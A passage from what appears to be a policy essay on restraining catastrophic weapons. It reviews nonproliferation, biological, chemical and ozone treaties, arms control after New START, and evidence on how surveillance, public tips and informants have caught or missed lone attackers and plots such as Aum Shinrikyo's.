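| Australia | Unclear | Low | Never built any |
| South Africa | Not listed | Not listed | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |

Two of the eight countries on the list acquired nuclear weapons when predicted, and two did so later than predicted. Pakistan and North Korea, the other newcomers among today's nine nuclear-armed states, weren't on the list.

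In January 1966, two years before any state could sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), American intelligence agencies expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years. These dates don't support the common view that the treaty, which took effect in 1970, explains the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. Kennedy's numbers were mostly about who could build a bomb, and many countries that could had little wish to. In 1985, the agencies gave weaker incentives as the main reason for the slow spread, but they also credited the non-proliferation system, especially because both superpowers had joined in running it.

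Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Only North Korea has left. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons.

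The effect of any treaty is hard to measure, mainly because states tend to join the treaties they already mean to keep. Suppose a treaty against nuclear weapons has no effect. Of 100 countries, 80 have little interest in nuclear weapons and a 0.5 per cent chance of pursuing them in any year, while the other 20 have a 7 per cent chance. All 80 of the first group join, along with 8 of the second. Members will then pursue weapons at a rate of 1.1 per cent a year and non-members at 7 per cent, which will make the treaty look very effective.

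CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 6 of 13 quantitative studies linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to less proliferation, while the other 7 had mixed results or found no significant relationship. The best study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, matched members with non-members that resembled them on many measures, including how likely each had been to ratify. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those rates held for a decade, about half of the non-members would pursue weapons, compared with 11 per cent of the members.

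Matching can only correct for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated, however, that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced the pursuit of weapons, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the decimal places in the estimates make it look.

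A treaty may later constrain even states that joined it willingly. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) makes this point, disputing the political scientist Jana von Stein's argument that treaties mostly screen for states that would have complied anyway. CSIS gives the hypothetical case of a government that ratifies a treaty sincerely and is succeeded by one that wants nuclear weapons. The new government must either cheat under inspection or expel the inspectors, and expelling them would reveal its plans to every rival.

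The NPT also had stronger enforcement than its text suggests. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that it worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy. These powers gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened states that didn't. Such threats had limits even when the target was weak. Lavoy recounts that in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, possibly together with the Soviet Union. Moscow refused, the United States had poor intelligence about the sites, and the White House decided that the risks outweighed the benefit.

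A system that depends on great powers is only as reliable as their interest in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that major powers are tempted to overlook violations by their friends and that enforcement tends to weaken once the danger seems to pass. In 1965 an American government panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, thought a major effort could stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but warned that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race.

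### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan, proposed about twenty years before the NPT, would have gone much further towards a partial singleton. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect all others. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Punishment for violations would be guaranteed, and no state could veto it.

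The demand for ownership came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the report's drafters unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection alone, in large part because of rivalry between nations. When states may run their own reactors, an inspector has to work out what each reactor is for. If only the international authority may run them, any reactor under national control is a violation, whatever its purpose. A monopoly therefore needs less intrusive monitoring than a set of limits, but it requires states to give up more sovereignty.

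Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss controls. His plan kept the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American plan then went to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and got no further.

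The public quarrel was over the veto, but that may not have been the decisive issue. Dean Acheson, whose name was on the earlier report, thought Baruch's insistence on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would help wreck it. Punishing the Soviet Union for building bombs would have meant war, whatever the voting rules.

The order of the steps was probably a greater obstacle. The American plan would have put Soviet mines and plants under foreign management while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. Each government was asking the other to move first and trust a promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Most UN members also leaned towards the United States, so the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in any international body and had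 reason to doubt that the authority would stay neutral.

The failure is a single case in unusually bad conditions, with one side holding a monopoly and the other working in secret to break it, so it doesn't prove that such an authority could never be created. The American monopoly lasted only four years, which shows how little time there may be to create one.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

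The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but five of the treaty's members have a veto there and could use it to block action on complaints against themselves.

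The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its records. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and developed biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked there and in the related military programme. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described his work, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. Kelly's observation that large projects meet more resistance evidently does not always hold when a state runs the project and can punish anyone who talks.

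Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that great powers signed a ban on biological weapons that nobody could check because they cared little about these weapons. A pathogen might spread back to the side that released it, and nuclear weapons did the same job better. British analysts at the time judged that germ warfare would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. Governments could accept the risk of a violation because it wouldn't endanger them much. But the Soviet government spent heavily for years on Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, so at least one great power must have valued these weapons more than this explanation implies.

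Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, defends the Biological Weapons Convention despite the Soviet breach. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists who worked on them could not admit it to their colleagues. He thinks the ban has probably greatly reduced the role of these weapons in world affairs, though he grants that nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. His argument applies better to ordinary states, which need reputable scientists, than to the danger that concerns Bostrom, because a single program like Biopreparat could cause a catastrophe if it made something that can't be contained.

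Negotiations on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. A new working group has been meeting since 2023, and its seven subjects include compliance and verification, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In August 2026 delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, but still disagreed widely on controls over the transfer of biological materials and expertise. They had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

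According to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In the same message he accused unnamed states of military biological activity abroad under peaceful pretexts. The state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General the following month to review the procedure for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. A review could modernise the rules, which date from 1990 and need revision, but it could just as easily weaken one of the few procedures that can begin without the Security Council's consent.

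### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The biological weapons treaty has no such body. According to Trager, this is because governments thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield than biological ones, so they wanted proof that their rivals had given up chemical weapons.

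The Chemical Weapons Convention has succeeded in eliminating the stockpiles that its members declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023, under OPCW inspection.

Syria is the hard case for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013, before Syria had joined, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had taken them out of the country during a civil war.

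The declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN–OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by a large majority to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The only military punishment came from outside the convention, when the United States struck Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. Bashar al-Assad's government fell to rebels in December 2024, and the new government is working with the OPCW to find and destroy what remains. The British Ministry of Defence's October 2026 statement, *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, praises that progress and accuses Russia of continuing to use chemical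 weapons, which Russia denies.

So the inspectors removed most of a large arsenal, but only after a superpower had threatened force, and they couldn't stop the government from using what it had kept. The 2018 vote is relevant to designing a limited authority because members could work around a great power's veto to identify who had carried out an attack, but not to decide how to respond.

### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

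The non-use of nuclear weapons in war is not the result of a treaty. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes it to a taboo, a shared sense that using them is unacceptable. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the other side couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons, such as Vietnam. Even officials who disliked the taboo had to take it into account. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed.

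Deterrence is a simpler explanation for why nuclear powers have not used these weapons against each other, since each feared retaliation. It explains less about Vietnam, where the United States did not use them against an opponent that had none. A third view attributes much of the record to luck, and its supporters cite near-misses that leaders did not know about or control.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it had a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain, cut off from Moscow, wanted to prepare the weapon, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

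Believers in deterrence can point out that Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out of the crisis because they feared a nuclear war. They can also cite Petrov, who reasoned that nobody would start such a war with only five missiles. But the threat of swift retaliation, which deterrence relies on to keep the peace, also made the false alarm dangerous. The taboo might explain some of the reluctance aboard the submarine. It has little bearing on Petrov's decision, because it forbids striking first, and an officer who believed the warning would have thought the Americans had already done so. The luck account emphasizes that another officer might have been on duty, but nobody can rerun either night to test it.

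We can conclude less from the long record of nuclear non-use than people tend to assume. The table covers the 81 years since 1945, on the assumption that the chance of nuclear use was the same in each year.

| Chance of use per year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The record of nuclear non-use is evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent or more. But it is only weak evidence on whether deterrence and the taboo work very well or the yearly risk is 1 per cent, which would make nuclear use more likely than not in the coming century. A single use might not cross Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it could start a larger war.

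### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main exception among environmental treaties. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans, and Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Every country has joined. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries for the cost of switching. The protocol therefore had the kind of enforcement that Hoffman and colleagues found to matter.

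It also had advantages that a treaty against misuse would mostly lack.

| Condition | Ozone | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Firms could sell replacement chemicals | None will satisfy an attacker who wants the destruction |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Few for fissile material, potentially very many for pathogens |
| Detection | Anyone can measure the gases in the air | A weapons programme can look like ordinary research |
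| Cost of a breach | A slower recovery | Possibly a catastrophe |
| Motives | Nobody wants a hole in the ozone layer | A few people want the harm |

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of these emissions, but if work on a pathogen went undetected for that long, a population might not survive.

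The trade restrictions and the fund are most worth copying. Governments could refuse to sell laboratory equipment to countries that reject inspection, and could help poorer countries pay for secure laboratories. These measures would affect states and suppliers, but police would still have to stop lone attackers.

### Do great powers give up weapons they need?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If this pattern holds, it would limit what any future treaty could do. They test the claim against the ban on biological weapons, the Outer Space Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the table lists three more cases.

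| Agreement | What the powers restricted | What they still had | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships | Cruisers and submarines | Japan left in 1936 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union cheated |
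| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Most missile defences | The threat of retaliation | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Declared stocks destroyed |

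The INF Treaty eliminated a whole category of modern missiles and let each side's inspectors into the other's bases. That makes it look like the best counterexample to the claim, but both sides could still reach the same targets by other means. The 1972 missile-defence treaty fits the claim even better. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the defences available then wouldn't have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

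The superpowers did once discuss a true exception, at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev explored eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence. Still, both leaders were willing to consider the idea, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't inevitable.

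All six cases fit the claim, but the claim is hard to refute. Once a state has given up a weapon, historians can usually find a substitute for it or decide that it was never much use. There have also been few chances for an exception. If only five powerful technologies have lacked a substitute, and the great powers restricted none of them, a true restriction rate as high as 45 per cent would still be consistent with that record at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

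If the claim is true, it is discouraging about weapons that could win a war, including any that would make Bostrom's "safe first strike" possible. It is less discouraging about pathogens that would kill friend and enemy alike, since a government gives up little by renouncing them. The harder task with pathogens is checking whether everyone has kept the promise.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that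 Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they were still observing the limits.

For three years, then, little supported the limits except each side's wish that the other would keep to them and whatever satellites and spies could detect. This was a weak form of the repeated game, in which detection was slower and there was no third party to judge compliance.

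New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Donald Trump never accepted. He called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China, which refused. On 6 February the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries also restored a high-level link between their armed forces that they had cut in 2021.

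The talks didn't follow. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported no dialogue on the subject in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said that the statement set no ambitious goals and wouldn't force countries to comply. The five recognised nuclear powers had jointly made the same pledge in January 2022, less than two months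 before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Reagan–Gorbachev statement of 1985 used the same formula and came two years before the INF Treaty, but the two governments were already negotiating over their missiles when they issued it.

China's growing arsenal makes a successor treaty harder to design. The Los Angeles Times puts it at over 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020, and Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. Washington wants any new agreement to include China, and Moscow replies that it should then include Britain and France as well. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, Britain and France together, both demands could be met only if China, Britain and France had none. A new treaty therefore requires at least one of the two largest nuclear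 powers to accept fewer warheads than its potential enemies have in total, and to trust that those enemies won't join forces against it.

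## What monitoring has caught and missed

Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what someone is growing in a rented laboratory. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann concluded that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. They doubt that present levels of monitoring are enough, because the illegal drug trade still moves very large sums in secret after decades of police work, and a hidden weapons laboratory could use the same channels.

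Their paper distinguishes three styles of monitoring. A state can watch its citizens, citizens and officials can watch one another, or automated monitors can collect information and reveal it only if something crosses an agreed threshold.

### Who watches, and who sees

Bostrom describes, without endorsing, an extreme form of surveillance from above called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer". The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs monitor the officers.

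Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about US$140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He claims only that falling costs may soon make the system affordable, not that anyone could build it at that price today. He adds that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. Keeping governments from abusing the system is a harder problem than paying for it, since they have often used far weaker surveillance against their political opponents.

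In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin proposes "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens can watch the officials and companies that watch them. He compares society to a restaurant, where diners rarely stare at other tables because the other diners would catch them. If there were paper screens between the tables, snoops could peer through the gaps unseen.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that information is worth more to people who already have power. A police officer who learns a citizen's secret can do more with it than a citizen who learns an officer's secret. Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that secrecy helps the powerful even more, and that free societies have long coped by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against companies. Brin also pointed out that American judges kept throwing out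 cases against people who had filmed the police.

Two-way transparency does more to restrain the watchers than to stop an attack. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, Brin notes that cameras, nearly all of them privately owned, helped police catch the Boston Marathon bombers quickly. The cameras did not prevent the bombing. Openness is also risky where knowledge itself is dangerous, because anyone who could inspect a pathogen laboratory's work could also learn from it.

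Tripwire monitoring is meant to avoid both the abuses of top-down surveillance and the loss of privacy that comes from people watching each other. Peterson and colleagues describe a network of automated agents under "confinement", which reveal nothing to any human unless clear criteria agreed in advance are met. They cite an early attempt called ThinThread, which William Binney set up at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and the agency could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The safeguards were evidently feasible, but the people they were meant to restrain could remove them.

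Nielsen has a related idea, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as people enjoy now. By "provably" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He has no design yet, but he is encouraged that designers have hardly explored the alternatives, because most existing systems developed with little outside oversight and no effective competition. He also remarks that surveillance is "much more naturally a monopoly" than computing. If so, a system of many independent watchers may be hard to sustain.

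Peterson and colleagues want many watchers because they distrust any central authority. Their final design is a network of machines that watch everyone, including one another. Since watching alone doesn't stop a fast attack, the machines would also take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. Peterson and colleagues write that such a system would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force".

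That makes the network hard to distinguish from a singleton. No person rules it, and its parts may belong to many owners, but together those parts can overrule everyone. If one group can change the network's rules, that group holds supreme power, but if nobody can, the founders' mistakes are permanent. The least dangerous version would probably forbid only a short list of acts and require many independent parties to agree on any change, which would make it close to a partial singleton.

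The network would also be hard to start safely. Much of it could be designed on computers before anyone could build it, and whichever side could build it first might use it to attack the others. Peterson and colleagues therefore want all sides to deploy it at the same moment. They concede that a side might strike first because it fears a rival will, and they see no simple answer.

### Who knew beforehand

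Friends, relatives and colleagues often notice that something is wrong, which is the oldest form of monitoring and requires no technology. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no common profile, but the attacks were rarely sudden and other people generally knew about the person's grievance, ideology or intentions. Family or friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism in 64 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent somebody knew details of the preparations.

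Other studies report lower figures. The London defence institute RUSI (2016) found that 46 per cent of lone attackers had revealed their extreme views or their intentions to someone. Religiously inspired attackers told friends or family in 45 per cent of those cases, and right-wing attackers in only 18 per cent, so a programme that relies on friends and family will miss a larger share of right-wing attackers.

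The FBI's 2019 study is even less encouraging. It covers 52 lone attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, according to the Department of Justice. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that somebody else knew of the research, planning or preparation in only 25 per cent of them. In 92 per cent of cases at least one person knew the attacker's state of mind or ideology, but iHeart's *Domestic Terrorists Rarely Isolated, FBI 'Lone Offender' Report Says* (2019) reports that only about a quarter of those people told the police.

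Part of the gap between 58 and 25 per cent probably comes from the choice of cases. The FBI looked only at attacks that took place, whereas Gill and colleagues included people whose plans had failed. Suppose somebody knows of the preparations in 58 of every 100 plots, police stop 44 of those, and the 42 secret plots all go ahead. Then 56 attacks take place, and somebody knew beforehand about 14 of them, or 25 per cent. The two studies are therefore consistent with most plots that other people know about being stopped, but they don't prove it, because they also differ in period, country and definitions.

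### How plots were stopped

Counts of foiled plots give a more direct measure. RAND, an American research organisation, collected 640 cases from 1995 to 2020 of attacks and plots in public places that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people. Giving Compass reports that more than half of the plots ended before anyone was hurt. RAND's *Key Takeaways for Preventing Attacks* credits reports from the public for about two-thirds of the attacks prevented.

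By contrast, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, found that tips from the community or the family were the main reason a plot was foiled in only 17 per cent of cases. According to The American Prospect, a third study, of 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, found that police officers or members of the public supplied the first clue in more than 80 per cent of foiled plots. The most recent count, Zoschak and Keneally's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), found 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots with links to extremism, online radicalisation or violent grievance.

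| Data | Plots stopped | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 640 mass-attack plots, 1995–2020 | More than half, before anyone was hurt | Public reporting in about two-thirds |
| START, 121 jihadist plots, 1993–2017 | 82%, wholly or partly | Surveillance 36%, informants 29%, tips 17% |
| The American Prospect, 86 plots, 1999–2009 | Not reported | First clue from police or public in over 80%, from intelligence in 19% |
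| Zoschak and Keneally, 74 incidents, 2025 | 47% | Not reported |

The studies disagree about tips partly because they cover different kinds of plots. RAND's cases include many school shootings, where classmates may see a threat online. START's cases are all jihadist plots, and the FBI concentrated its surveillance and informants on those after 2001. The studies also measure different things, so they may classify a plot differently if a neighbour's remark supplied the first clue and surveillance later stopped it.

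Family tips started the investigation in only three of START's cases. That is very few, even allowing for the different samples, given that 64 per cent of attackers had family or friends who knew of their plans. Giving Compass cites earlier research that people are much more likely to do nothing, or to try talking to a potential attacker themselves, than to report. Better reporting may therefore be the cheapest improvement, and it would not require people to wear cameras.

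*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots and found that agencies usually stopped them by obtaining very precise information about a specific group's plans, and seldom by clever analysis. Local police and domestic security work supplied this information more often than foreign espionage did. This favours dispersed monitoring, at least for ordinary terrorism, because someone has to be close enough to the group to learn the details.

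CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that people who act alone are harder to catch than members of a group. START classified only 14 per cent of its plots as the work of true lone wolves, but 63 per cent of the definite and possible lone wolves had some success, compared with about 13 per cent of everyone else, as implied by the totals. Informants can't infiltrate a plot that involves only one person, so a technology that let one person do the work of a team would remove that way of catching plotters.

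### What the record leaves out

All these databases leave out plots that came to nothing without anyone noticing, so monitoring catches a smaller share of plots than the figures suggest. In START's data, 82 per cent of jihadist plots were foiled, but the share would be 41 per cent if another 121 had fizzled out unnoticed.

Some of the plots that police stopped would have collapsed anyway. This is a bigger problem for the interception rate, which covers only attempts that would have done harm. In START's data, outside intervention stopped about 90 plots before they had any success, while 25 plots had some success. The interception rate was 78 per cent if all 90 would otherwise have worked, but 47 per cent if only a quarter would have.

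START lists 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the first expression of intent but stopped only at the point of attack. In most of these, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to try to use them. Critics call some such cases entrapment, and a suspect who needed the FBI to provide the bomb might never have found one elsewhere.

In *Terror Queues*, Kaplan (2026) tries to estimate how many plots are under way undetected. From prosecutions and known attacks, he counted 35 jihadist plots in the United States over 9.8 years. Court records show that plots lasted 270 days on average. Multiplying the rate of new plots by their average length gives 35/9.8 × 270/365, or about 2.6 plots in progress at any time, with seven as a cautious upper limit. The estimate includes plots that police hadn't yet found but not plots that never came to light, so it has the same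 bias as the databases. Kaplan also points out that a low number could mean either that the country spends too much on counterterrorism or that the spending is why there are so few plots.

His model shows how hard it is to raise an interception rate that is already good. He treats plots as customers and undercover agents as servers, except that these customers avoid service. Agents busy with one plot can't look for another. Suppose there are *m* free agents, each of whom finds any given plot at a rate δ, and that undetected plots reach the point of attack at a rate μ. If agents stop every plot they find, the share they stop is

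δ*m*/(δ*m* + μ).

When the free agents together find plots four times as fast as plots mature, they stop 80 per cent of them. Doubling the number of agents raises the share to 89 per cent, and doubling it again raises it to 94 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 250 times as many agents as reaching 80 per cent. Halving the speed at which plots mature has the same effect as doubling the number of agents, so once policing is fairly good, controls on scarce materials may be a better investment than more informants.

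### A thousand false alarms for each plotter

Automated surveillance might overcome the shortage of agents, since software can watch everybody. But when plotters are very rare, even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. If one person in a million is a plotter, a system that catches every plotter but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

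| Share of innocent people flagged | False alarms per plotter | False alarms among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | 800,000 |

Bostrom suggests that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A system would need the accuracy in the last row to meet even that ratio, and it would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

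The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. If the Panopticon's software flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would have 8 million recordings to check. At five minutes each, this would take about 83,000 people a day, a modest staff for a world police force. A second check can remove most of the errors. If it wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of false alarms, every thousand would leave ten. But each check may also miss plotters. Two checks that each miss one plotter in ten will together let 19 per cent go free, which is far too many if a single success could kill billions.

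Existing agencies already have this problem. Kaplan quotes a Justice Department audit according to which the FBI recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, and found that the overwhelming majority had nothing to do with terrorism. At the rate in his data, about 12 jihadist plots would have begun in that time, or one for every 9,000 reports. (The reports covered other kinds of terrorism too, so the true ratio was somewhat better.)

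Asking the public to report more would give investigators more reports to check. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 ordinary people through an online panel. Of these, 22.6 per cent knew of someone with an extremist ideology, and 7.8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If the second figure held in a country with 50 million adults, 3.9 million people would have something to report. Lone terrorists differed from the public on many measures, such as criminal convictions and diagnosed mental disorders, but no single factor predicted violence.

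Combinations of warning signs do better, although studies that look only at attackers exaggerate how well. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) retrospectively assessed the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history and found that he had shown 13 of the 18 signs on a checklist. To judge how well a score of 13 predicts violence, an investigator would also need to know how many people reach it and never hurt anyone.

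RAND's researchers also tried using machine learning on written descriptions of their 640 cases to find what predicted high casualties. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* reports that the models produced nothing the researchers could act on. The best explanation for the patterns the models found was that deadlier attacks had longer write-ups.

The base-rate problem affects specific tips less than it affects mass screening. A relative might report a plan that gives a date and a place, and very few innocent people write such plans. This is probably why Dahl found precise local information so useful.

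### Warnings that led nowhere

Information prevents misuse only if someone acts on it. The Japanese police had years of warning about the sect Aum Shinrikyo. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families of its members, disappeared with his wife and baby son, and a relative found an Aum badge in their flat. The police treated the family as missing until members of the sect confessed to the murders in 1995. In June 1994 the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was gravely ill from it.

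Later that year police found chemical traces of sarin in soil near an Aum compound where neighbours had complained about fumes. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun published the finding on 1 January 1995. Police were preparing a large raid for 22 March, but on 20 March the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

Officials were wary of investigating Aum because it had legal status as a religious organisation and the Japanese state had persecuted religious groups before 1945. The sect also sued its critics readily. Separate prefectural police forces handled the different cases and shared too little information. Making sarin was not a specific crime in Japan until parliament banned it in April 1995. A stronger national police force might have connected the cases sooner, and a clearer law would have let local forces act, but neither remedy requires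 a world authority.

Aum also illustrates the bias in the record. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, once from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The authorities learned what had happened only after the 1995 subway attack, so a database of biological attacks compiled in 1994 would have included none of these attempts.

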